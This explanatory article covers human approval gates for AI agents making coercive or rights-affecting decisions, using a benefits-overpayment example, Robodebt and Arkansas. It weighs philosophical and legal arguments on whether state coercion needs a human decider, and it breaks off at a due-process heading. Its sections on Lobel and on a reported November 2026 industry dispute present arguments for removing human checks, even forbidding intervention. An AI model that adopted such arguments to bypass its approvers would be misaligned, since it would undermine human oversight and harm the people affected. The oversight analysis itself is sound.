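# Human approval of high-stakes decisions by AI agents: when it is required and how approval gates are designed

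## What is a human approval gate?

A human approval gate is a point in an automated process where the system cannot act until a person with authority approves. That person is the approver, and the recorded approval is the sign-off. Approval gates are older than AI. For example, a bank uses one when it requires a second signature on a large payment. They matter more now that companies and governments give work to AI agents, which carry out actions as well as recommend them. Some of that work involves decisions about people, such as whether someone keeps a benefit, gets a job or goes to jail. People disagree about which of these decisions need a gate, and whether any would still need one if the AI made fewer mistakes than the approver.

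### Where the gate sits in an agent's work

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features: an agent plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Most current agents are built around a large language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots), with written instructions, some stored memory and a set of tools. A tool is anything the model can use to get information or act outside itself, such as a database query, an email account or a payment system. Each request to use a tool is a tool call.

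An agent works in a loop, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes as perceive, retrieve, plan, act, observe. The model receives the current state of the task and any relevant stored information, plans a next step, issues a tool call, gets the result and revises its plan. The model only requests the call, as structured text, and ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, executes it. A gate sits between the request and its execution. The harness holds the call, shows it to the approver, and then runs it, drops it or sends it back with a correction. An instruction telling the agent to ask first is not a gate in this sense, because the harness would still execute a call that the model issued without asking.

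Take a benefits agency whose agent looks for overpayments. In one file it finds that a claimant has apparently received €2,400 too much, and it proposes to recover the money by withholding €200 a month from her benefit for twelve months. The work has four steps:

1. The agent matches the earnings that the claimant declared against the earnings that her employer reported to the tax office.
2. It calculates what the agency should have paid her and subtracts that from what the agency did pay.
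3. It writes to tell her that she owes the difference.
4. It changes the payment instruction, so that her next benefit arrives €200 short.

Each step takes one or more tool calls, and a gate could stand in front of any of them.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, was similar but used plain data matching and no AI agent. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes how the scheme compared tax records with the income claimants had declared and turned discrepancies into debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed them without checking them properly. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), by Engin, Gordon and colleagues,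 notes that it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

### Coercive and rights-affecting decisions

Unlike the steps before it, withholding the €200 is both a coercive and a rights-affecting decision. A coercive decision is one that the state enforces against a person's will, such as detention, seizure or a fine. A rights-affecting decision changes a person's legal position or has a comparably serious effect, such as the loss of benefits, work or credit.

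The categories overlap, but they are not the same. A bank that refuses a loan may seriously disrupt the applicant's life, but it doesn't coerce anyone. If the claimant agrees to repay €200 a month, her case no longer involves coercion either, although her income still falls. An agent that deletes a company's customer database has made neither kind of decision, however much the mistake costs.

EU data protection law has a threshold close to the rights-affecting category. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect them, according to *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide to trustworthy AI. A decision is solely automated when it lacks meaningful human involvement, which roughly means review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. Lawyers disagree about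 what satisfies that test.

### Before, during or after the action

A gate is one way for a person to oversee a system. In live monitoring, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. In review after the fact, a person examines a decision that has already taken effect, through an appeal, an audit or a check on a sample of cases.

In practice, gates, monitoring and review differ in what happens when the human does nothing. With a gate, the claimant keeps receiving her full benefit until an official approves the cut. With monitoring, the system deducts the €200 unless the official spots the case in time. With review, the system has already deducted it, and if review means an appeal, the claimant has to do most of the work of getting it back. The EDPS similarly regards oversight of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before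 the output takes effect.

The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. Roughly, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision, a human on the loop monitors the system as it runs, and a human in command decides whether and when to use it at all. In ordinary use, "human in the loop" has become much looser. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to any arrangement in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data while a system operates. Under that definition, an agency can truthfully report a human in the loop even if no payment ever waits for human approval.

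Agent software usually mixes the forms. IMDA describes a scale of human involvement that starts with a person reviewing and approving every action. Further along, the agent needs approval only for significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and then only for critical ones, such as deleting the database or making a payment above a preset amount. At the far end nobody approves anything, though someone may audit the record later. Zhou and colleagues also describe a conditional gate called an escalation trigger. The agent runs alone until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then it halts and asks a person. Any of these designs needs a rule for when the approver does not reply. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default when supervisors cannot be reached. If the agent proceeded by default instead, the gate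 would become mere monitoring whenever the approver was away.

### Catching errors and owning the decision

The phrase "human in the loop" has several origins, according to Mitchell and colleagues. In aviation, the human's role was to prevent unintended harm, while in the debate over autonomous weapons it was to authorise consequential actions. These roles give different reasons for building an approval gate.

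One purpose of an approval gate, as in aviation, is to catch errors. Agents sometimes take wrong actions with costly or irreversible results, and developers cannot eliminate all of these through testing because nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible system could take. In a benefits case, for example, an employer may have reported a year's bonus as a single month's pay, and an official who knows payrolls might notice. The natural measure of a gate with this purpose is its catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful proposals that the approver stops.

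An example with invented figures shows how this reason weakens as agents improve. Suppose an agent sends an official 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. The official catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2% of the right ones, so the gate prevents 50 bad decisions and blocks 18 good ones. If the agent improves until only 10 proposals in 1,000 are wrong, the same official prevents 5 bad decisions and blocks about 20 good ones. The gate may still be worth keeping, because wrongly taking money from someone who lives on benefits does more harm than recovering a real debt late. But its value shrinks as the error rate falls, and if errors were the only concern, a sensible agency would remove the gate once the agent was accurate enough.

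The other purpose of an approval gate is to make a person responsible for the decision. *A-SAW* (2026), for example, describes a workflow for drafting software architecture documents with AI agents. A draft carries the agent's name until a human expert reviews it. In production use, the practitioner's name replaces the agent's, and signing transfers responsibility to the practitioner even if the text does not change.

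Engin and colleagues make a much stronger claim about the state. They distinguish answerability from accountability. Good logs can make a system answerable, because anyone with access can inspect how it arrived at €2,400. Accountability requires someone who bears responsibility and whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. They argue that a human must take part in the decision itself when it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that no rule can specify in advance, and that remote supervision or later review is not enough. They call these decisions the non-delegable core. They also argue that having a second AI system check the first does not help, because the longer chain of authority still ends with nobody who can answer for the result.

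That argument doesn't depend on the error rate, so it could still hold even if human approval were no longer needed to catch errors. Engin and colleagues leave open whether human judgement is any better than the machine's, and they concede that a well-designed system can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. In an election, a model that predicted every citizen's vote perfectly would identify the right winner, but nobody would have elected that person. Some acts clearly get their legitimacy from who performs them, though it is much less clear that stopping €200 of somebody's benefit is one of them.

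In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that those who judge should be people who could themselves be judged, because judgement is then a form of self-rule. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) hold that this reason stands even if machines become demonstrably superior "in every utilitarian sense". Their model case is the criminal jury. The argument fits a salaried benefits official less well, though officials can also lose their jobs and become claimants.

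Opponents of a right to a human decision argue that the principles behind it support, at most, a right to a better decision, which a machine may provide. Cox (2026) calls this the Better Decision Argument in *Hardwiring Hercules?*. If it is correct, whether a human makes the decision doesn't matter in itself, and an agency may judge its approval gates solely by the share of errors they catch.

The dispute affects the gate's design. An agency that only wants to catch errors would put a payroll expert close to the matching step, might check only a sample of cases, and could let other software do part of the checking. If the agency wants a human author for each decision, an official with legal power over benefits has to approve every case at the point where payments stop.

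### How a sign-off becomes empty

Three terms describe how approvers fail. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, as when an official believes the screen despite having a payslip on the desk that contradicts it. Approval fatigue is the decline in an approver's attention as requests accumulate. Rubber-stamping is approving what a system proposes without examining it. It can result from bias or fatigue, but it can also be a reasonable response to a manager who counts files closed per hour, as in Robodebt.

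Approval without review is useless for catching errors, but whether it makes the approver the author of the decision is harder to settle. Under a rule like the one in *A-SAW*, people who sign take on responsibility even if they haven't read what they are signing, which gives them a reason to read it. Engin and colleagues ask for more than a formal human presence. Similarly, the EDPS treats a decision as effectively automated if the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

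### Which of the four steps should wait?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, sorts an agent's actions by how easily someone can undo them. Reading, searching and calculating need no gate. Recoverable actions, which in the handbook include sending an email, require only that the user be notified. Irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as sending money or deleting data, need approval first. By analogy, the agent would do the matching and the calculation without a gate, send the letter and notify an official, and get approval before the withholding.

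It is less clear whether the letter should need approval. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that call for approval, along with payments and permanent deletion. That seems the better classification for a debt notice, because although the agency can send a correction, the claimant may already have borrowed money to pay. But she knows her earnings as well as anyone, and a letter that reaches her before any money moves lets her point out the mistake. Holding the letter for approval would delay that.

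Nearly everything that could be wrong with the decision arises in matching and calculating, which look harmless because they change nothing outside the agency's files. When the proposal to withhold reaches an official, the screen shows a debt of €2,400 and twelve instalments, and the arithmetic is correct. If the agent matched the claimant to another woman's tax record, the error occurred three steps earlier, and the official will find it only with the original records and the time to read them.

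## Does state coercion need a human decision-maker to be legitimate?

Suppose the benefits agency fixes the fault, so that its new system hardly ever confuses two claimants and makes fewer mistakes over a year than the agency's most careful officials. A human approver might then introduce more errors than she catches. In that case the agency could no longer defend the approval gate as a safety check, but it would still have to explain what gives the system the authority to stop someone's payments.

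Legitimacy here means the right to make a decision and enforce it, whatever the decision's quality. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that many writers ask when automated decisions are fair, but few ask why those who control the systems may decide at all. They add that those who do ask often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. The two are easy to confuse because legitimacy is both a descriptive and a prescriptive category, as Engel (2026) points out in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A survey can measure whether claimants would accept the system, but not whether they ought to.

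### Authority as a service

The theory that looks kindest to the machine comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and defends what he calls the service conception. An authority, on this view, serves people by helping them do what they already have reason to do. The conception has three parts:

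- **Dependence.** An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- **Normal justification.** An authority is legitimate over people if they are likely to act better on those reasons by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement.
- **Pre-emption.** A legitimate directive replaces the reasons behind it. People should not put it on the scales beside them and weigh everything again.

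For example, two traders who take a dispute to arbitration gain nothing from the ruling if each keeps weighing it against his own view of the contract.

The service conception's test does not specify that an authority must be human. The claimant has reason to repay what she owes and no more, so if the system calculates that sum better than she or any official can, following it seems to pass the test. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies the test to government by AI, starting from the difference between a theoretical authority, which gives reasons to believe something, and a practical authority, which gives reasons to act. A good weather model is a theoretical authority. Under the service conception, a theoretical authority with a good enough record could become a practical one.

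Pre-emption has an awkward result for approval gates if the official is treated as the person under the system's authority. If she would pay the right benefits more often by accepting every proposal than by judging each one, reason would require her to rubber-stamp them all. The only exception would be where she has relevant knowledge that the system lacks, because authority on this theory varies by person and subject. A pharmacologist, for example, need not defer to the government about drug safety even if most citizens should.

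Raz's theory supports decisions by machine less than it first appears to. It excludes matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well, such as choosing a spouse. One could argue that how a political community treats its poor is another such matter. The theory also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate, as Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A claimant who has never seen the machine's error rate can't do that, so the agency would have to publish convincing test results as well as pass the tests.

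The third feature matters most here. The normal justification test tells people when to treat a directive as binding, but a deduction from a bank transfer isn't a directive. The agency takes the €200 whether or not the claimant accepts its reasoning. Even if she ought to repay, a further argument is needed to show that this agency may make her do so by this means. Critics have long seen a related gap in Raz's theory. Raz himself discusses the objection that his theory overlooks a special bond between rulers and ruled that political authority needs, and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* concludes that the test fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

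### What makes the system boss?

David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, has given the objection its best-known form. His target is the claim that those who know best should rule, which Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, calls the epistocratic claim. *Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out the reasoning behind it, in substance, like this:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. A small elite knows them.
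3. If there are true answers, those who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

Many defenders of democracy attack the first two premises. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others, but rejects the third premise, that knowing better entitles someone to rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy. The argument for letting the agency's software act alone is the same, with "the system" in place of "the elite". Assuming that the software decides better than officials supplies the first two premises but does not support the third.

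In a 2006 exchange in Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who was arguing for giving economic experts more power, Estlund argued that an expert's superior knowledge can't justify rule to everybody if some reasonable citizens could doubt that knowledge. The room for reasonable doubt depends on the decision. There is little when the question is whether a claimant received €2,400 too much, because anyone with the payroll and the benefit rules can check. There is more when a judge sets a prison sentence, because people who agree on every fact still disagree about what punishment is for, so a system can outperform judges at sentencing only by a standard that someone has already chosen.

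Jason Brennan, who defends rule by the well-informed, agrees that expertise alone gives nobody power over others. But he argues, in a reply Caplan quotes with approval in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, that incompetence is a reason to deny someone power. This is a serious point in the agency's case, because a claimant can reasonably object to losing money because of an official who makes twice as many mistakes as the available alternative. But disqualifying the official doesn't authorize the machine to decide instead.

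Estlund's question about what makes someone boss applies equally to a human official. Neither being human nor being wise makes her boss. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he insists that the question isn't rhetorical and that legitimate bosses can exist. The official would answer that a legislature created her office and somebody lawfully appointed her to it. If that is what makes her authority legitimate, a legislature could presumably give the same power to software, unless something about the act itself requires a person.

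### Acts that only an official can perform

Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, two Israeli legal scholars, think some acts do have that character. Dorfman and Harel, in *Reclaiming the Public*, distinguish acting for people from acting in their name. A parent decides for a child. A public official, when things go well, decides in the citizens' name, so that they can regard the decision as theirs and must take some responsibility for it. The argument against the machine runs roughly as follows:

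1. Some acts, punishment above all, have their proper value only as acts of the political community.
2. An act belongs to the community only if whoever performs it defers to the community's perspective, within a public practice that stays open to political guidance.
3. An AI system cannot meet that condition.
4. So a punishment that an AI system imposes isn't the community's act, however well it fits the crime.

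The idea began in Dorfman and Harel's work on private prisons. In *The Case Against Privatization* (2012), they argue that a private jailer may do everything a sentence requires and still only conform to the state's order without executing it. The jailer acts on a private judgement about how to do the task well. An official gives up that private standpoint and works out with other officials what the public interest demands, while politicians can still redirect them.

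Their chapter on AI, *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), supports the third premise with three conditions: decisions made in the public's name must be transparent, open to participation and open to challenge. Algorithms often fail these conditions, and the chapter attributes this to the structure of such systems, so waiting for better ones won't solve the problem. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) raises a related worry about how far machine learning in public administration compromises the public character of official decisions.

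A contractor's employee would also fail the second premise, so the argument does not rest on anything special about humans. If an agency hired an outside firm to staff its approval gate, it would have a human in the loop but, on this theory, would not be making a public decision.

Alexander Volokh, a law professor who describes his outlook as instrumentalist, replies in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026) that he doubts the second premise. If a friend sincerely tries to buy the present I would have chosen, he argues, the friend is buying it for me, but the choice is still the friend's. The idea that government acts in its citizens' name is even harder to sustain when millions of them disagree with one another, and he concludes that government acts for people and never in their name. He also points to juries, which condemn in the name of the community if anyone does,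 even though the law deliberately keeps politicians out of the jury room. Similarly, shopkeepers may briefly detain suspected thieves, and private citizens may make arrests. Unless these practices are illegitimate, which Dorfman and Harel don't believe, openness to political guidance isn't necessary for legitimacy.

Another of Volokh's tests for arguments against privatisation also applies to automation. He says that critics who cite a past failure should imagine a clever advocate who writes a better contract for next time. A clever advocate of automation would publish the system's rules, let claimants put their case before any deduction, and give ministers a way to change its instructions overnight. Dorfman and Harel would have to show that the result would still not be public. They could say that the system takes no part in a community of officials. But they also define representation as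 letting citizens' actual views control the decision, and software that tracked those views closely might do that better than a tired official with opinions of her own. Their case ultimately rests on a "deeply held intuition" that public institutions can have value in themselves, which gives readers who don't share that intuition little reason to agree.

The legal philosopher John Gardner thought the search for acts that only officials can perform was unnecessary. In remarks reported in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, he complained that this approach compares public and private providers one service at a time. An opponent of privatisation can instead consider how the whole system of government changes as one function after another is privatised. Automation could have a similar cumulative effect. Each automated step in the benefits case might compare well with a human doing it, but after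 ten years the agency might employ nobody who could run the scheme if the supplier's software failed.

### Agencies that automate their own expertise

The standard justification for letting unelected US agencies exercise power that the Constitution gives to Congress is that the world is complicated, and agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that an agency gives up both expertise and flexibility when it hands its decisions to software it doesn't understand, and so undermines its own claim to that power, whether or not it follows the correct procedure in each case.

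Their leading example is from Arkansas. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed and used an algorithm instead, hoping to save money. The system cut an amputee's hours of care because he had no "foot problems". Nearly half of the state's recipients were worse off, and some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or access to a toilet. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. They and their partners had missed the errors that the claimants found, and often lacked the expertise to find them.

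This is damning evidence about how governments buy software, but it is a limited argument for human sign-off because the Arkansas system was bad. If a system assessed needs better than nurses do, justifying agencies by their expertise would seem to support using it. Calo and Citron would also allow the technology, but they want agencies to choose tools that strengthen the case for having agencies. Even with a superior system, the expertise justification would still require people who understand the system well enough to correct it, though they need not be the people who sign individual cases. An Arkansas official with an approval button would have seen the same unexplained number of hours, and the nurses who had the expertise were gone.

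### Someone to answer for the decision

Engin and colleagues argue on grounds of accountability that a human must take part in any decision by the state to coerce someone. Their argument needs two premises: that a person the state coerces has a claim to face somebody who stands to lose something if the decision was wrong, and that software has nothing to lose.

The premises support the weaker claim that a human must answer for state coercion. Ministers answer for thousands of decisions they never saw, and employers pay for the negligence of their staff. Volokh observes that the law makes people liable for their agents because this improves incentives and compensates victims. This liability doesn't depend on their having made the agents' choices. A legislature could make the head of the benefits agency answerable for every deduction and require automatic compensation for each wrongful one.

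Robodebt gives some reason to distrust that arrangement, because responsibility was unclear even with ministers and senior officials above the scheme. Naming an official on every file at least gives an investigator somewhere to start, but that official tends to be junior. An official who must clear 200 files a day has little control over any of them, and if a scandal breaks, the people who set the target can easily blame her.

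Blame also differs from liability. The state can pay compensation when nobody has done wrong, but blaming someone means saying that she had a choice and made it badly. A claimant can therefore blame an official for the decision in her case only if the official considered it. If the official signed without reading, the claimant can blame her for how she worked, but hardly for deciding that this family could manage on less.

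### Judges who could stand in the dock

No system of compensation can satisfy role-reversibility, the requirement that those who judge could themselves be judged. According to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, role-reversibility gives judgement a "there but for the grace of god" quality, as when jurors know that they could one day be defendants. Their premises are that judgement among equals must be a form of self-rule, and that self-rule requires roles that could in some meaningful sense be swapped. On those premises, software can't judge people as their equal, because it never stands trial.

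Taken literally, the second premise would also disqualify some human decision-makers. An immigration officer who is a citizen can't be deported from her own country, and a juvenile court judge will never again be a minor. If their decisions can be legitimate, either role-reversibility requires only a hypothetical swap of roles, or something else justifies the decisions. A hypothetical swap is a weak reason to exclude machines.

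In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises another objection: role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and a court with AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. Human judges must live under the law they apply because a judge who is exempt from it may grow careless or cruel. A machine has no privileges to protect, so the ideal could be necessary only for human judges. This objection is strong against anyone who values role-reversibility because it restrains judges, but weaker against the claim that equals should be judged by equals, since on that view the relationship is itself the end.

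Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later connected the idea to mercy, which they regard as central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A program can reduce penalties, but if it does so under a rule, the lighter penalty is what the law prescribes, whereas mercy comes from somebody who could rightly have insisted on the full amount. The program's accuracy doesn't change this. Even if the claimant owes the full €2,400, an official may decide not to pursue her because her child is in hospital.

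Letting officials show mercy also allows favouritism, since an official who spares one family may not spare another with an unfamiliar name. An agency can leave room for mercy without having a person approve every case. It could let the system make deductions and give any claimant a quick way to ask a person to waive them, although those who most need mercy often don't ask.

### Dignity and Huq's alternative

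People who dislike automated decisions often say that the system treats them as a number. Stated as an argument, the thought is that respect for a person requires somebody to consider her as one, that software considers nobody, and that a coercive decision by software therefore insults her even when it is right. (In the debate over weapons the same thought carries more weight, because the decision kills.)

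Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* gives the fullest reply to the argument from dignity. He argues that in high-volume systems such as welfare and criminal justice, a hearing before a human can itself be undignified. A powerful stranger goes through your failings and ranks you in a few minutes, perhaps in front of other people, and may decide against you out of dislike. Being judged by an indifferent machine could be kinder. He also suspects that the wish for a human is partly habit, and that what feels dehumanising now will seem ordinary to the next generation. But a defender of dignity could accept that human decisions are frequently undignified and ask for better human decisions.

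Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects dignity and other grounds for a general right to a human decision. He tests four possible justifications and finds that none supports such a right: accuracy across the population; the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons; the worry that machines decide without proper reasoning or attention to the individual; and harm to society at large.

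On accuracy his answer is that humans win only sometimes, and that their biases are harder to correct than a program's. On reasons he points out that officials make many serious decisions without giving any, from street stops to the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case. A defendant with no legal training may find the court as much of a black box as an algorithm. (Whether accuracy can replace a hearing is a separate question, which belongs to due process.)

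Huq also draws no sharp line between human and machine decisions. People choose what a system predicts, gather its data and decide what happens at each score. He suggests that a demand for a human decision is best read as a demand about when people take part, since they always take part somewhere.

Huq proposes a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human one. In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its probabilities come true at the stated rate, so that 30% of the files it marks as 30% likely to contain an overpayment do contain one. Calibration is easy to achieve and not worth much alone. If one file in ten contains an overpayment, a program that gives every file a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between claimants. Huq's proposed right includes more than calibration. *A Right to a Better Decision*, legal scholar Cary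 Coglianese's review of Huq's article in The Regulatory Review, quotes him as wanting a decision that "folds in due process, privacy, and equality values".

Huq limits his proposal to decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which good historical data exist. These include welfare, bail and sentencing predictions, but not many of the questions that civil and criminal trials now settle. According to The Regulatory Review, he also concedes that machines may do worse than people where a decision involves a fundamental choice of values. Many of the coercive decisions that trouble Estlund's reasonable citizens involve such choices.

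His argument is almost entirely about whether the person affected gets something worse from a machine than from a human. It largely leaves open whose act the decision is, which is the question Dorfman and Harel ask. The two questions are separate because a claimant could receive a perfectly calibrated answer from a body that had no right to decide.

### A duty to automate

Orly Lobel, a law professor, goes further than Huq in *Automation Rights* (2024). She finds it odd that lawmakers insist most on a human in the loop when the stakes are highest, since that is when mistakes do the most harm. She argues that where a system has proved safer, fairer or more accurate than people, citizens should have a right to demand it and the state should have a duty to use it. In some circumstances, she argues, the law should even forbid humans to intervene. She says lawmakers currently list the machine's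 faults without comparing them with anything. She wants them to compare humans and machines on current performance, access at scale, opacity, how easily failures can be detected, prospects for improvement and liability.

Aviation is her best precedent. In some airspace, aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Pilots give up control because the margin is small. Huq describes a city that made the opposite choice. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to relying on human judgement, and it found far fewer.

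The overpayment example shows what such a choice costs. Let *p* be the share of the system's proposals that are wrong, and take the same official as before, who stops half of the wrong proposals and mistakenly rejects 2% of the right ones. Her gate prevents as many errors as it creates when

0.5*p* = 0.02(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* ≈ 0.038. Once fewer than about 38 proposals in 1,000 are wrong, she adds more errors than she removes. At 10 in 1,000 she blocks about four correct deductions for every wrongful one she prevents, so the gate pays for itself only if a wrongful deduction is at least four times as bad as a debt left uncollected. Many people would accept that ratio for someone living on benefits. At 1 in 1,000 the ratio is about 40 to one, and anybody who keeps the gate is paying for something other than accuracy.

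Lobel's evidence supports automating safety decisions better than it supports automating coercion. Everyone on board an aircraft wants to avoid a collision, so better performance is enough to justify automation there. Her treatment of criminal justice is brief and too confident. She writes that risk-scoring tools reduce racial bias overall, although ProPublica journalists reported in 2016 that such software was biased against Black defendants. In some of her most persuasive public-sector examples, such as automatically clearing old criminal records for people who qualify, the state gives something or lifts a burden, so no one needs protection from coercion. An agency could follow her advice for underpayments, sending money as soon as the system finds that it owes some, and still require an official to approve deductions.

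### The dispute of November 2026

A cruder version of the argument reached the news on 25 November 2026, when Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. The report also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

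Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in his speech *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

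Amodei's distinction is sensible at the extremes but doesn't help much with the benefits agency, because collecting €200 a month is both a task and a small act of governing. Burnham's principle also leaves the case open, because a government that can switch the system off keeps control of it in one clear sense, even if no official reviews any of the deductions.

### What one signature adds

Under that sense of control, everyone who wants a human author for each decision arguably already has one. The legislature decided who owes what. The head of the agency tested the system against that law, adopted it and can withdraw it. Each deduction carries out what they chose. Some countries treat speeding this way, and a camera reading leads to a fine without any officer weighing the case. Many people resent these fines, but few think them illegitimate because no officer weighed the case.

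The reply is stronger than it looks, because approving the adoption of a system can be more public than approving its individual decisions. A minister can announce the adoption, parliament can debate it and voters can punish the government for it. The official who approves individual decisions is unelected, and hardly anyone outside her office knows what she approves. If legitimacy comes from a link between citizens and decisions, it isn't obvious that her approval makes that link any closer.

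How much a human official can add depends on how much the rules leave open. Dorfman and Harel hold that the state needs officials, and can't simply instruct a willing outsider, because the tasks it sets are "typically underspecified" and leave "broad margins of discretion" (quoted in Volokh). When the law fixes a debt to the cent, the legislature has already decided what is owed, so the official can check the sum but has nothing left to decide.

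The monthly rate may be different. If the law says only that recovery must not cause undue hardship, legislators have not decided whether this claimant can live on €200 less, so a person or a system still has to. The head of the agency approved a system with good results across thousands of cases, which amounts to accepting that a few claimants, whom nobody could yet name, would suffer hardship. The head should answer for that policy, but approving it did not involve judging this claimant's circumstances. An official who reads about her rent and medical costs, and has the power to say no, does judge them. An official who signs without reading has not decided her case, even if the signature makes the official liable.

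Legislators can leave less to judgement by writing tighter rules, for example by capping every deduction at a fixed share of the benefit. This makes the upstream reply more convincing, but it also means treating different households alike. Legislators can do much less of this with imprisonment, because the decision depends on the seriousness of one act and the prospects of one person, and few people would want a table to settle both in advance. An agency that accepted this reasoning could let the system calculate and collect debts under a strict cap, and send a case to an official whenever a larger deduction or any claim of hardship required a judgement that the rules had not already made.

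## What does due process add when the system is more accurate?

Due process is the legal principle that the state must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. In the United States, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the Constitution require it. The procedure usually includes notice of what the state intends and why, a chance to answer, an impartial decision-maker, reasons for the decision, and review by somebody who can reverse it. An agency that let its software collect small debts alone, and used an official only for hardship cases, would still have to follow such a procedure for everyone. Human approval is not one of the usual elements, and an early case shows that it can't replace them.

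### Three officials and no hearing

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered how New York City stopped people's welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified had to discuss it with the recipient before recommending that the payments stop. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. The recipient could also send that official a written statement. The payments stopped only if the official upheld the decision.

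Two officials had to approve, and a third reviewed the case on request. The Court still held the procedure unconstitutional, because the recipient could not appear before the official who made the final decision, give evidence orally or question the witnesses against her. The caseworker could pass on her side of the story but had usually gathered the facts against her. The Court required a hearing before the payments stopped, because a person with no other income may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits".

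A hearing brings in facts that are missing from the agency's records, which are all an approver reads. If an employer reported someone else's wages under the claimant's number, three officials can read the file carefully and all agree on the wrong answer.

### Which elements need a person?

Software can give notice, and might do it better than many officials. The notice has to arrive in time and be specific enough for the claimant to find the mistake. If a letter lists the earnings month by month, with the employer's name, a claimant who never worked there will see the error at once. A letter that only mentions an overpayment of €2,400 is too vague for that.

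The chance to answer is harder to classify. In *Goldberg* the Court required that recipients be allowed to speak, partly because many could not write well enough to defend themselves, and partly because a speaker can see which points the decider thinks important and respond to them. It left open whether writing would be enough where nobody disputes the facts. A conversational AI system could offer both advantages of speech, at any hour and in the claimant's own language. A procedure alone can provide a hearing if being heard means only that what the claimant says can change the result, but a person is needed if it means that somebody has understood her situation.

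Questioning adverse witnesses also needs some adaptation when one of them is a program. In the overpayment case, the witnesses are the employer who reported the wages and the program that attributed them to the claimant. She can question the employer, but the nearest equivalent for the program is to see the data it used and test whether different data would have changed the result.

Under the same ruling, an impartial decider may already know the case but must not have taken part in the determination under review. The decider must therefore be independent of whatever produced the proposal. Even though software has no personal stake in defending an earlier decision, running the same program on the same data isn't an independent review. The rule also applies to the approver at a gate, so once she has signed the withholding, someone else must hear the claimant's challenge to it.

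The Court said the decider should give reasons and name the evidence, but need not write a full opinion. A program that applies written rules can print the ones it applied. A language model can write plausible reasons for almost any result, so an agency that uses one would have to show that the stated reasons produced the decision.

American law most clearly involves a person at review, because the last stage of review is a court. EU law also gives people rights to contest some automated decisions. But a judge sees a case only after a claimant objects, and many claimants never do.

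### The balancing test

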